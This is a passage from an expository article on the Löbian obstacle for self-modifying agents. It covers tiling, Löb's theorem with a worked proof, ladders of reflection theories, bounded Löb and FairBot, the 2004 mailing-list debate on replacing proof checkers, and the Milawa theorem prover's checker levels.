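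Their model leaves out the time a search takes, which matters in Schmidhuber's lever example. There, the machine loses at least 100 cycles of reward if it finds another proof first, and 10 if it switches immediately. Even if the unchanged machine found the best possible rewrite, it could not make up the difference, so the target theorem still holds in that case despite the objection.

### Having A1 recheck every proof

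A simple way to avoid line 4 would be for A0 to send each proof to A1 and wait for approval before it writes anything. A1 could then check the proof of does(a) → G line by line in its own theory and accept the conclusion directly, without relying on any general belief about what A0 can prove. For the pair 2 and 6, this would take almost no time.

The arrangement requires A1 to keep running for as long as A0 does. A program that rewrites itself can't meet this condition, because the old version no longer exists by the time the new one finds its first proof. Even if both can run, A0 can act only as fast as A1 can check its proofs. If A0 finds 100 proofs a second, each 10 million lines long, and A1 checks a million lines a second, A0 can act only once every ten seconds, and 999 out of every 1,000 proofs are wasted. If A0 builds a successor, and that one builds another, they all still have to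 wait for A1 before each action. None of them can use a new axiom, however well supported, unless A1 already accepts it.

There is also a logical problem that a faster A1 would not solve. Before switching A0 on, A1 has to prove that the whole arrangement leads to D or G. It knows that A0 will act only after a later A1 has checked a proof, but the present A1 hasn't seen that proof. It therefore has to conclude that whatever its later self accepts will be true, which is line 4 with the later A1 in place of A0. The online post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes the same difficulty for any agent that wants to trust its future selves to prove that actions are safe. The agent seems to need to predict which actions they will take.

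A1 could avoid this by never asking whether its own future decisions will be good. Most software works this way. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's announcement accepted that this is the usual way to build agents, but expected sufficiently sophisticated ones to have some understanding of their own future behaviour. Such an agent might gather information because it expects the information to improve its later decisions. It would then be relying on the quality of decisions it has not yet made, even if it never changes its code. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent must justify leaving its code unchanged, as it must any other choice.

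### What it means for the design to tile

Now suppose an earlier agent, A2, is deciding whether to build A1. A2 has to prove that whatever A1 does will lead to D or G. A1 might write to the registers itself or build A0, and it will take either action only after proving that the action leads to D or G. So A2 doesn't need a separate argument about A0. It can reason about A1 the way A1 reasons about A0, and an A3 could reason about A2 the same way.

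A design tiles if every agent of that design can approve building another agent of the same design, so that the chain of successors can continue without limit. The successor must have the same goal, the same action criterion, and a theory that is no weaker. A builder with a stronger theory than its successor's could justify line 4, but each successor's theory would then have to be weaker than its builder's, and the chain would end.

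The agents don't have to be exact copies. A1 might find its numbers by trying pairs while A0 solves the equation, and A1's argument would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how the search works. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving system to change itself regularly while leaving most of its architecture intact most of the time. Improving the search is one such change.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want agents to treat themselves as part of the world and to judge every action, including changes to their own code, by one criterion. They also considered a scheme with two rules. An action that affects the outside world would need a proof that it achieves the goal, while a change to the agent's own code would need only a proof that the new code follows the same two rules. A1 would then never have to show that A0's theorems are true, which would close the gap. But they found that this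 scheme works only if there is a sharp boundary between the agent and the world, and real machines don't have one. A machine can plug in an extra processor or build a second machine, and if the rules forbid a certain change to its code, it could build a device that makes the change from outside.

The requirement that approval continue without limit comes from the way risks add up over successive rewrites. Yudkowsky argues in the announcement that self-modifications should not each add an independent chance of catastrophe. If every rewrite had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the chance of the goal surviving 100 rewrites would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With proofs, the risk lies mainly in the axioms. A false axiom may make even the first rewrite go wrong, but if the axioms are true, the hundredth proof is as reliable as the first.

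Tiling also preserves mistakes. Suppose the agents are meant to find two numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, but a programmer types 15 instead of 12. They will write 3 and 5, and each will correctly prove that its successor shares its goal. The successor with the useless search program can tile too, since an agent that never acts can approve another that never acts.

Demski and colleagues define tiling in a way that also covers agents that don't use proofs. One agent, the trustor, trusts another, the trustee, if it would not prefer to modify the trustee when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts the agent at later ones. The trustor could also be a person deciding whether to leave an AI system as it is. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are available, since a trustor might be content with a successor only because the trustor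 has no way to improve it.

They also point out that a desirable property is unlikely to tile by itself, because every other property the argument relies on must persist too. In the register example, A1's argument relies on the checker being accurate and on there being no other way to reach the write instruction. Suppose A0 keeps the rule that it acts only on proofs its checker accepts, but replaces the checker with a program that accepts everything. It would still be following its rule if it wrote 1 and 1 in the registers.

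## What Gödel's and Löb's theorems rule out

Before A1 can build A0, it has to prove that whatever A0 proves about its own actions is true. Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what A1 can prove about this when both agents use the same theory.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The sentence ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of ⊥", where ⊥ is an obvious falsehood such as 0 = 1, expresses this consistency in arithmetic, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including ⊥. The theorem applies to PA and to any consistent theory that adds axioms to PA, provided a program can recognise those axioms.

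The theorem restricts only what a theory proves about itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may still have a conclusive argument that a theory is consistent, and a stronger theory may prove it. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory can also prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem is about the soundness schema. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows if PA proves that some sentence is equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb answered him three years later with a more general result:

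If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T is PA or a stronger theory, and □ refers to provability in T. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it can prove φ. PA can therefore prove this implication for 1 + 1 = 2 but, if PA is consistent, not for 1 + 1 = 3. Henkin's sentence is provable because PA proves that the sentence follows from its own provability.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates the result with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with prime numbers. If PA could prove the statement "if PA proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the Riemann Hypothesis is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself. A mathematician could then settle the conjecture by showing that PA's proofs are reliable, without doing any work on prime numbers.

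### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. When T proves a sentence, it can also prove that the sentence is provable.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ). T can prove that joining a proof of "if φ, then χ" to a proof of φ gives a proof of χ.
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is D1 expressed as a sentence that T itself proves.

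The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's diagonal lemma states that for any property of code numbers that T can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to "my own code number has this property". A program can print its own code by a similar method. The proof of Löb's theorem applies the lemma to the property "if the sentence with this code number is provable, then φ", which gives a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

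Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Every line below is then a theorem of T.

| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | The supposition |
| 2 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | The diagonal lemma |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Line 2, left to right, and D1 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | Line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Line 4 and D2 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | Lines 7 and 1 |
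| 9 | ψ | Line 8, and line 2 from right to left |
| 10 | □ψ | Line 9 and D1 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

The proof uses the supposition only at line 8. Up to that point, T has shown that if ψ is provable, then φ is provable. The supposition lets T replace "φ is provable" with "φ". The result, "if ψ is provable, then φ", is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ, and φ follows.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ means the same as ¬□⊥, because ⊥ is false. If T proved its own consistency, Löb's theorem would give T ⊢ ⊥, so T would be inconsistent.

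T can't go from "a proof of φ exists" to "φ" because □φ only states that some number codes a proof, and PA's axioms allow objects beyond the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* explains that one of these extra objects could pass the test for coding a proof, with infinitely many steps. The conclusion of such a proof might be false. For example, if PA is consistent, adding the false axiom □⊥ to it gives another consistent theory, which proves that PA has a proof of 0 = 1 but never proves 0 = 1.

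### Checking every proof one at a time

A theory can still verify particular proofs. For any number n, PA can calculate whether n codes a proof of ⊥. If PA is consistent, it can prove that 0 does not code such a proof, that 1 does not, and so on for every number. But it can't prove the single sentence "no number codes a proof of ⊥". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that a general statement can be unprovable even when every instance of it is provable. Each instance takes its own calculation, and a proof has to be finite, so PA can't combine them all in one proof.

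Likewise, A1 can check any proof that A0 shows it, but it can't prove beforehand that all of A0's proofs will have true conclusions.

A different definition of "provable" gets around Gödel's theorem but doesn't help A1. The logician J. Barkley Rosser counted a proof of a sentence only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. PA can prove that no contradiction is provable in Rosser's sense. A1 might therefore give A0 a checker that rejects proofs that fail Rosser's condition.

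But A1 needs to know that A0's conclusions are true. Write Pφ for "φ is provable in Rosser's sense", and suppose that PA is consistent and proves Pφ → φ for every φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ρ that PA proves equivalent to ¬Pρ. In PA, Pρ implies ρ, which implies ¬Pρ, so PA proves ¬Pρ and therefore ρ. Since PA is consistent, no number smaller than the code of its proof of ρ codes a proof of ¬ρ. PA can check these finitely many numbers, so it also proves Pρ. It then proves both Pρ and ¬Pρ, which contradicts its consistency.

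### The Löbian obstacle

A1 had reached the point where A0 has a proof of does(a) → G, and it wanted to conclude that does(a) → G is true. Suppose that both agents use the theory T, and let a be the action of writing 1 and 1 in the registers. A1 needs this conditional:

□(does(a) → G) → (does(a) → G)

By Löb's theorem, A1 can prove the conditional only if it can prove does(a) → G. Writing 1 and 1 doesn't achieve G, so A1 would have to prove that A0 will never write 1 and 1. A1 could check this by running A0's search itself, but it would then be predicting A0's actions.

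A1 can't avoid the problem by treating all actions together. Let φ(a) stand for does(a) → G, and suppose T proves "for every a, if □φ(a), then φ(a)". T can also prove that if "for every a, φ(a)" is provable, then each φ(a) is provable. T therefore proves that if "for every a, φ(a)" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, T then proves "for every a, φ(a)". So A1 could justify relying on A0's proofs only if it could show, without relying on them, that anything A0 does will achieve the goal.

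This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, applies equally to the weaker goal "D or G", in which A0 may leave the registers alone. It also applies if A1's theory is stronger than A0's. A stronger theory proves everything T proves, so a proof in T that the stronger theory is sound would also show that T is sound.

The obstacle disappears when the successor's theory is sufficiently weaker. Suppose A1 uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and its successor A0 uses PA. ZFC can define the set of natural numbers and what it means for a sentence of arithmetic to be true of them. It can then prove that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, and conclude by induction on the length of the proof that everything PA proves is true. PA can't carry out this argument about itself because, by Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences of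 arithmetic.

A0 meets the same obstacle when it considers its own successor. It can approve a successor that uses primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which allows induction only for properties simple enough to calculate. In a University of Barcelona thesis, Papafilippou cites a result by Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that adding a soundness schema to PRA has the same effect as adding full induction. So PA is, in effect, PRA plus the assumption that PRA's theorems are true. The PRA agent would need a successor that uses a still weaker theory.

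### A ladder of theories

A designer can prepare for this descent by constructing a sequence of theories. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ contain the axioms of Tₙ and the soundness schema for Tₙ. The schema has to cover formulas with a variable, such as does(a) → G for every a. Logicians call this version uniform reflection.

An agent that uses T₃ can approve one that uses T₂, because T₃ has an axiom stating that T₂ is sound. In the same way, the T₂ agent can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The T₀ agent can still prove things and act on its proofs, but it has no soundness axiom that would let it approve another PA agent.

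A theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write such a theory, which would remove the need for a ladder. But the theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves every φ. An agent using it could prove that writing 1 and 1 achieves the goal.

The ladder can continue past all the finite rungs. Ordinals are numbers that extend counting beyond the finite, and ω is the first infinite one. After ω come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω² and ω^ω. The theory T_ω contains the axioms of all the finite rungs T₀, T₁, T₂, …. T_{ω+1} adds the soundness schema for T_ω, and the construction continues in the same way.

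An agent using T_ω can build a successor that uses T_n for any finite n, such as T₁₀₀₀ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, so it doesn't have to decide on the length of the chain until it builds the first successor. But once it has chosen n, the number of steps left is finite.

Starting higher doesn't change this. Each ordinal below ω² has the form ω·a + b, where a and b are natural numbers. A step down either lowers b and keeps a the same, or lowers a and lets the agent make b as large as it likes. Since a can fall only finitely many times, and b can fall only finitely many times between one fall of a and the next, the descent must end. More generally, no descending sequence of ordinals goes on forever, so every chain of successors that descends this ladder is finite. Other constructions avoid the descent, but each has some drawback.

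Yudkowsky compared the strength of an agent's theory to a telomere, the section at the end of a chromosome that gets shorter when a cell divides.

### What a weaker successor can no longer prove

Goodstein sequences show the strength an agent loses when it steps down from T₁ to PA. A sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with any exponents also written this way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written the same way in base 3, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it. The sequence continues like this, with the base rising by 1 each time, until the value reaches 0.

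Starting from 3, the values are 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, they begin to climb:

| Base | Value | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

This sequence does reach 0, but only when the base is 3 × 2⁴⁰²⁶⁵³²¹¹ − 1, a number with more than 121 million digits.

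The last column shows why the sequence has to end. Raising the base makes the value larger but leaves the ordinal unchanged, because ω has already replaced the base. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. Every Goodstein sequence therefore comes with a descending sequence of ordinals, which can't descend forever, so the Goodstein sequence must end. In *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, Rathjen (2014) describes how Goodstein found this correspondence, which he published in 1944. The ordinals involved are all below ε₀, the smallest ordinal greater than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

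Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA can't prove that every Goodstein sequence ends, although, as *Predicatively unprovable termination of the Ackermannian Goodstein process* (2019) remarks, a high school student could understand the statement. The reason is connected with an earlier result of Gerhard Gentzen's, which Pohlers describes in lecture notes on proof theory. For any particular ordinal smaller than ε₀, PA can prove that descents below it end, but PA can't prove this for ε₀ itself. PA can therefore prove that the Goodstein sequence starting from any particular number, such as 4, ends. But larger starting numbers need larger ordinals, and no single ordinal below ε₀ is enough for all of them.

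T₁ can prove the general statement. PA proves that, for every n, there is a proof in PA that the sequence starting from n ends. T₁ adds that whatever PA proves is true, so T₁ proves that every such sequence ends.

Suppose a user wants an agent to install a program that accepts any number, runs its Goodstein sequence to the end and then switches off a light. An agent using T₁ can prove that the light will eventually go off whatever number the user enters. Its successor using PA can prove this only after the user has entered a number. The loss has no practical importance here, since even the sequence starting from 4 would outlast any computer. But the successor cannot reason from "each of these statements is provable" to "all of these statements are true", as its builder did when approving it.

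The Paris–Harrington principle, a strengthened form of a theorem in combinatorics, makes the connection with soundness more explicit. PA proves every instance of the principle but not the principle itself. According to *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024), the principle is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA. This limited form of soundness means that PA never proves a false sentence of the form "there is a number such that...", where a calculation can test each number.

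### A Gödel machine with a faster proof search

The Löbian obstacle also affects one of the first improvements we might expect a Gödel machine to make, speeding up its own proof search. Suppose the machine has time to examine 100 candidate proofs. It finds a version of itself that uses the same axioms and examines the same proofs in the same order, but twice as fast, so it will get through 200. A programmer would adopt this version immediately.

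The machine first has to prove that the new version has higher expected utility. The first 100 proofs may cause no difficulty, because both versions would respond to them in the same way, though at different times. But the new version will also examine proofs 101 to 200, and it will rewrite itself if one of them shows that another rewrite would help. The machine has to show that such a rewrite really would help, or at least that the expected harm is smaller than the expected gain.

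The programmer would reason that the new version will change itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, so it will be one. To reason the same way, the machine would have to assume that its own theory is sound. It could check proofs 101 to 200 itself, but then the faster search would have saved nothing. If these proofs are varied enough, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length suggests that the machine could show they were all safe only if it could prove directly that the further rewrite helps. In that case, it could commit to that rewrite without the extra search.

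This argument is informal and hard to make precise. The new version will reach proof 101 only if none of the first 100 has led it to rewrite itself, so the machine needs to rule out harm only in that situation, and it is difficult to work out what the machine could prove under this assumption. The argument therefore leaves open whether a Gödel machine will ever speed up its proof search. It shows only that the machine can't use the programmer's reason for doing so and would have to find another.

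In Schmidhuber's lever example, the machine does have another reason, because the reward has a known ceiling and the replacement program no longer searches for proofs. A machine could keep searching by adopting a new searcher with weaker axioms, but each such replacement would weaken the axioms further.

### Starting very high on the ladder

One objection is that a finite chain can be long enough. If a system will rewrite itself 50 times, a designer could start it at T₅₀, which leaves a weaker theory for each successor. The extra axioms are also reasonable to accept. If everything PA proves is true, then the soundness schema for PA is true, so T₁ is sound, and the same argument applies to each later theory. Most of the facts an engineer needs are probably provable in PA or something weaker, so the successors would lose little everyday competence as they moved to weaker theories.

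This is a reasonable answer for a system that makes a small, known number of major changes. It works less well for a system that changes itself constantly, because even a trivial edit uses up a rung if the edited program still acts on its own proofs. A system that started at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ and rewrote itself once a second would reach PA in less than 12 days. Starting at T_ω only lets the system choose a larger number at its first rewrite.

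An agent can't move back up the ladder to a stronger theory. To approve a successor that uses T₆, an agent at T₅ would have to prove that T₆ is sound. Because T₆ includes everything in T₅, this would also prove T₅ sound, which T₅ can't do. The human designers accepted T₆ because they trusted T₅ and saw that adding its soundness schema was safe, but nothing in T₅ lets the agent repeat this reasoning. An agent at the bottom of the ladder therefore lacks an ability its designers used, and a longer ladder only delays the point at which this matters.

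The ladder also has no highest rung from which to start. Solomon Feferman proved that extending it far enough along the infinite ordinals yields a proof of any true sentence of arithmetic. *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (2024) gives a new proof of this result. The result does not give a designer unlimited strength, because extending the ladder requires a program that describes the ordinals involved, and different descriptions of the same ordinal can give different theories. Choosing a description that leads to the desired theorem can be as hard as knowing that the theorem is true.

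### Machines that search only short proofs

Another objection is that Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while a real machine has limited time and memory. A0 might never read a proof longer than a million characters. A1 would then need only a weaker conditional:

If φ has a proof of at most k characters, then φ.

The notation □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k characters". For any fixed k, PA can prove □ₖφ → φ for every φ, because there are only finitely many strings of that length to check. If one of them is a proof of φ, then PA proves φ. If none is, PA can prove that □ₖφ is false by checking them all. The conditional follows in either case, so the objection is correct, though incomplete.

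The list is too long for this method to be practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, so a builder approving a successor limited to 100-character proofs would need a proof far too long for any computer to store. That successor could then approve only an agent limited to proofs of a single character or so. Proof lengths would shrink from each agent to the next, just as the axioms grew weaker in the earlier descent.

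Some other proof might be much shorter than the list. Ideally, A1 would have one proof that treats k as a variable and covers every limit at once. Critch's paper limits what such a proof could achieve. His bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, and a limit f(k) on the length of its proofs:

If T ⊢ for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then there is a number k̂ such that T ⊢ for every k > k̂, p(k).

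For example, let p(k) be the statement that A0, when it reads only proofs of up to k characters, leaves the registers in an acceptable state, and let f(k) be k. Suppose A1 can prove, for every k at once, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then A1 can also prove that p(k) is true for all sufficiently large k, without assuming that any such proof exists. So, as with the original theorem, A1 can prove the general conditional only if it can also prove p(k) itself for all sufficiently large k.

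The theorem requires f(k) to grow fast enough, because a proof that another proof exists is usually longer than the proof it describes. Critch measures this expansion with a function E, and f(k) must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c. If E is roughly proportional to length, as Critch expects for real theorem provers, f(k) only has to outgrow log k, and a limit as low as √k is enough.

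The proof follows the eleven lines above, with a length attached to each □. The self-referential sentence becomes ψ(k), which is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) grows faster than log k but more slowly than f(k). Writing k in binary takes about log k digits, so applying a general proof to a particular k adds only about that many characters. When k is large enough, the added lengths total less than f(k), and the assumption about p(k) applies just as line 1 did at line 8. The result is a general proof of ψ(k) of fixed length. Applying it to a particular k takes about log k more characters, which keeps the total below g(k) when k is large, so p(k) follows.

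Critch used the theorem to study two programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof, up to a length limit, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough. The statement "both cooperate" follows from the existence of a short proof of it, so by the bounded theorem it is provable, and both programs find a proof. This is surprising because each search seems to depend on the other, which suggests that both should fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none answered correctly at first.

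*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls this "a solution to the Löbian Obstacle that leans into Löb". This description fits the two FairBots better than it fits a builder. FairBot's code makes it cooperate once it finds a proof, so "if it is provable that we cooperate, then we cooperate" is true by design, and it follows by Löb's theorem that they cooperate. A1 can't make G true this way, because what the registers hold after A0 writes to them doesn't depend on what A0 has proved.

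## Replacing a proof checker with one that accepts nothing new

Löb's theorem stops a builder from proving that everything its successor can prove is true, but the builder can still compare one proof checker with another. Suppose a system uses a theory T and a checker that accepts exactly the proofs in T, and is considering a new checker that reads proofs in a shorter format. T may be able to prove that every sentence the new checker would accept already has a proof in T.

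As before, □φ means that φ has a proof in T. Write □_new φ for "the new checker accepts some proof of φ".

| Claim about the new checker | Formula | The formula when the new checker is a copy of the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness schema: whatever it accepts is true | □_new φ → φ | □φ → φ |
| Relative guarantee: whatever it accepts was already provable | □_new φ → □φ | □φ → □φ |

By Löb's theorem, T can prove □φ → φ ("if a proof of φ exists, then φ") only when it can prove φ. But T can prove □φ → □φ for every φ, because it has the form "if p, then p". Löb's theorem doesn't restrict this relative guarantee, because its conclusion is that a proof of φ exists, not φ itself.

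We can also write the relative guarantee as a single sentence in T's language: "for every sentence, if the new checker accepts a proof of it, then it has a proof in T". We can't do this with the soundness schema, because we would need a formula in that language that defines truth, and Tarski's theorem rules that out.

Davis and Myreen describe a typical shortcut in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (2015). Their logic has no primitive rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A". It has the axiom "not A, or A" and a rule called cut, which goes from "A or B" and "not A, or C" to "B or C". Applying cut to "A or B" and the axiom, with A in place of C, gives "B or A". A new checker could accept the swap as a single step, and a simple program could expand each swap into this longer derivation. T can prove, by induction on the length of a proof, that the expansion always gives a proof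 the old checker would accept.

### When a theory approves a bad checker

The relative guarantee is only as reliable as the theory that proves it, and even a consistent theory can prove it when it is false. Let F be PA plus the false axiom that PA has a proof of 0 = 1. F is consistent if PA is. Since F contains PA, it proves that F also has a proof of 0 = 1, and therefore that every sentence has a proof in F. So F proves the relative guarantee for any new checker, including one that accepts every string as a proof of every sentence. That checker would accept any string as a proof of 0 = 1, although F's old checker would never have accepted one.

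To rule this out, T must be right whenever it proves that a proof exists. It is enough for T to be 1-consistent, the property mentioned in connection with the Paris–Harrington principle.

A builder needs to assume only that T is consistent if the proof names a conversion program, like the one that expands the swaps, and shows that it turns every proof the new checker accepts into one the old checker accepts. Suppose the program always finishes but this claim about it is false. Then the program fails on some particular proof, and running it on that proof yields a proof in T that it fails. If T had also proved the claim, T would be inconsistent.

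### The exchange of October 2004

Yudkowsky raised the problem of replacing a proof checker while criticizing the Gödel machine on the SL4 mailing list on 19 October 2004. He argued that before the machine could switch to a new checker, it would have to prove the soundness schema, which states that if the new checker accepts P, then P is true.

Ames (2004) replied that people get by with a reasonable level of doubt, and that a designer could let a machine do the same, with as little doubt as the designer liked. This proposal changes the standard, so it doesn't settle whether a machine that does require proof can replace its checker.

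Ben Goertzel and the computer engineer Wei Dai thought a machine could justify replacing its proof checker. Goertzel suggested that the machine only had to prove that if the new checker accepts P, then either P is true or the old checker would have accepted it. Wei Dai pointed out that a new prover is meant to be faster, not to prove new theorems, so the machine would need to prove only that the new prover proves exactly the same theorems as the current one.

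Wei Dai's condition is stricter than the relative guarantee because it also excludes checkers that accept too little. A checker that rejects every proof accepts nothing new, so it satisfies the relative guarantee, but it would be useless.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, replied to both of them on 21 October that the Gödel machine requires a proof that a rewrite raises expected utility, which a proof of equivalence doesn't provide. He imagined a machine whose problem solver keeps pressing a button that delivers the equivalent of an electric shock. Rewriting the solver to do the same thing twice as fast would not be an improvement.

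For example, suppose the machine has 1,000 cycles left and presses the button once every 10 cycles. Doubling its speed would let it press the button 200 times instead of 100. This would lower its total utility by 100 if each press is worth −1, and raise it by 100 if each press is worth +1. The proof that the new solver does exactly what the old one did is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the rewrite helps.

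A faster proof search can have the same fault. The machine with the false axiom about a rewarding lever would find its mistaken proof sooner and waste more time on the lever.

Yudkowsky noted that the designer could add an assumption that the existing system works, which is useful knowledge if the system does work. But if the assumption covers the proof checker, the designer has to add it without running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems.

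Goertzel and Wei Dai were right that replacing a checker doesn't require the soundness schema, and Yudkowsky asked for too much in his original objection. But he was right that the Gödel machine as Schmidhuber designed it can't take advantage of this, because its only test is expected utility. Wei Dai replied that, with suitable axioms, the only way to prove that a new checker had higher utility could be to prove that it was equivalent to the old one and faster. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this, since he knew of no formal system for expected utility.

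### Two tests instead of one

In his message of 21 October, Yudkowsky sketched a repair that uses his critics' idea. The machine could replace its proof checker if it proved that the new one accepts only theorems the old one would accept. Any other rewrite would still need a proof that it raises expected utility, and this proof could assume that the checker's theorems are correct. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that the machine could safely make this assumption.

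The repair has several drawbacks. The machine no longer judges every change by one criterion. It is also no longer fully self-modifying, because some parts, such as the connection between the checker and the rest of the program, have to stay fixed. The new checker would also need to contain the test for its own replacement, so the old theory would have to describe itself with that test included. Yudkowsky had not worked out the mathematics and warned that the argument could contain a catastrophic flaw. In another message, which Fidika (2004) quotes, he added that it was unclear how the machine would judge an admissible checker to be better than the one it had.

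He did not think the repair solved the deeper problem. He wanted an AI that could weigh the merits of classical and intuitionistic mathematics. Intuitionistic mathematicians don't accept the general law that every statement is either true or false, so from the same axioms they can prove only some of what classical mathematicians can. Under the relative guarantee, a machine could switch from a classical checker to an intuitionistic one but never back, because the classical checker accepts more. Under Wei Dai's condition it could not switch in either direction, and neither test depends on which kind of mathematics is better.

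Fidika, another participant, thought that dividing the machine into compartments could not remove a more basic limit. A string of bits is incompressible if no program shorter than the string prints it. Suppose the machine's task is to print the first incompressible string that is 2,000,000 bits long, and that its code and a description of the task take up 1,000,000 bits. Writing the number 2,000,000 takes 21 more bits. If the machine printed the right string, 1,000,021 bits would be enough to produce it, so the string would not be incompressible. Rewriting its own code doesn't help the machine, because the original code determines every later version unless new information comes in from outside. Fidika concluded that such a machine would have to rely on its environment to help choose its improvements. The task is far from anything an engineer would ask for, but the argument applies to all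 self-rewriting programs, whether or not they use proofs.

### Milawa's eleven levels

Milawa, a theorem prover Jared Davis wrote for his PhD, replaces its own checker in the way Goertzel and Wei Dai suggested. Its kernel, the part that decides what counts as a theorem, is 1,700 lines of Lisp code. The first 800 lines define a proof checker, which accepts only proofs that spell out every step using the primitive rules of the logic.

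Proofs of this kind can be very long. Davis and Myreen give the example of a short lemma stating that any element of a list is smaller than the list. The proof that Milawa's user interface generates for it contains 4,712,680 "conses", the ordered pairs from which Lisp programs build their data. When they tried to write out the proofs they needed about Milawa's more powerful methods, the files became too large to be practical.

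The kernel therefore has a command called switch, which installs a new checker. The command works only after the user proves that for every proof the new checker accepts, there is a full-length proof of the same formula that the original checker accepts. Davis and Myreen call this the fidelity claim. It is the relative guarantee, with the original checker as the old one.

Milawa uses the command repeatedly as it starts up, moving from Level 1, the original checker, to Level 11. Level 2 accepts rules such as the swap from "A or B" to "B or A" as single steps. Level 3 adds rules about basic functions. By Level 10 the checker can replace a term with an equal one wherever certain conditions hold, and at Level 11 it accepts a whole sequence of proof-finding methods as one step. Each level's checker verifies the proof that the next level satisfies the fidelity claim. According to lecture slides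 by Myreen (2019), all the proofs together fill a 4-gigabyte file with more than 500 million distinct conses, and checking them took 16 hours on a state-of-the-art Lisp system.

On the ladder of theories, a system that changed its checker ten times would have to move to a weaker theory each time. Milawa changes its checker ten times without weakening its axioms, because no level has to prove that another level's theorems are true.

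Milawa also has the fixed parts that Yudkowsky expected such a system to need. The test for new checkers is in the kernel's command loop, which the switch command can't change. Because the test always refers back to the Level 1 checker, a new checker doesn't have to contain the test for its own replacement. This avoids the self-reference that Yudkowsky had not worked out, but it means Milawa can never change its standard for accepting checkers.

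The fidelity claim is about a function in Milawa's logic, while the program that checks the proofs is written in Lisp. If the two differed, the user could prove the claim about one function and install another. The kernel prevents this by creating the Lisp program from the same definition it adds to the logic. It also requires a proof that each recursive function, meaning one that calls itself, eventually finishes. Without this rule, a user could define f(x) = 1 + f(x), which would give f(0) = 1 + f(0) and contradict the theorem that no object equals itself plus 1.

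Milawa requires a proof only that every formula the new checker accepts was already provable with the old one, so it would let a user install a checker that rejects everything. The kernel doesn't test whether a new checker is an improvement. Davis chose the levels and the order in which to install them.

### Verifying the first checker

Milawa's later levels depend on the original checker, Level 1. If Level 1 accepted a proof of a false statement, the later levels could too, without violating the fidelity claims. Davis and Myreen used a different theorem prover, HOL4, to show that Level 1 is sound. HOL4 works in higher-order logic (HOL), which allows statements about all functions and all properties as well as about individual objects.

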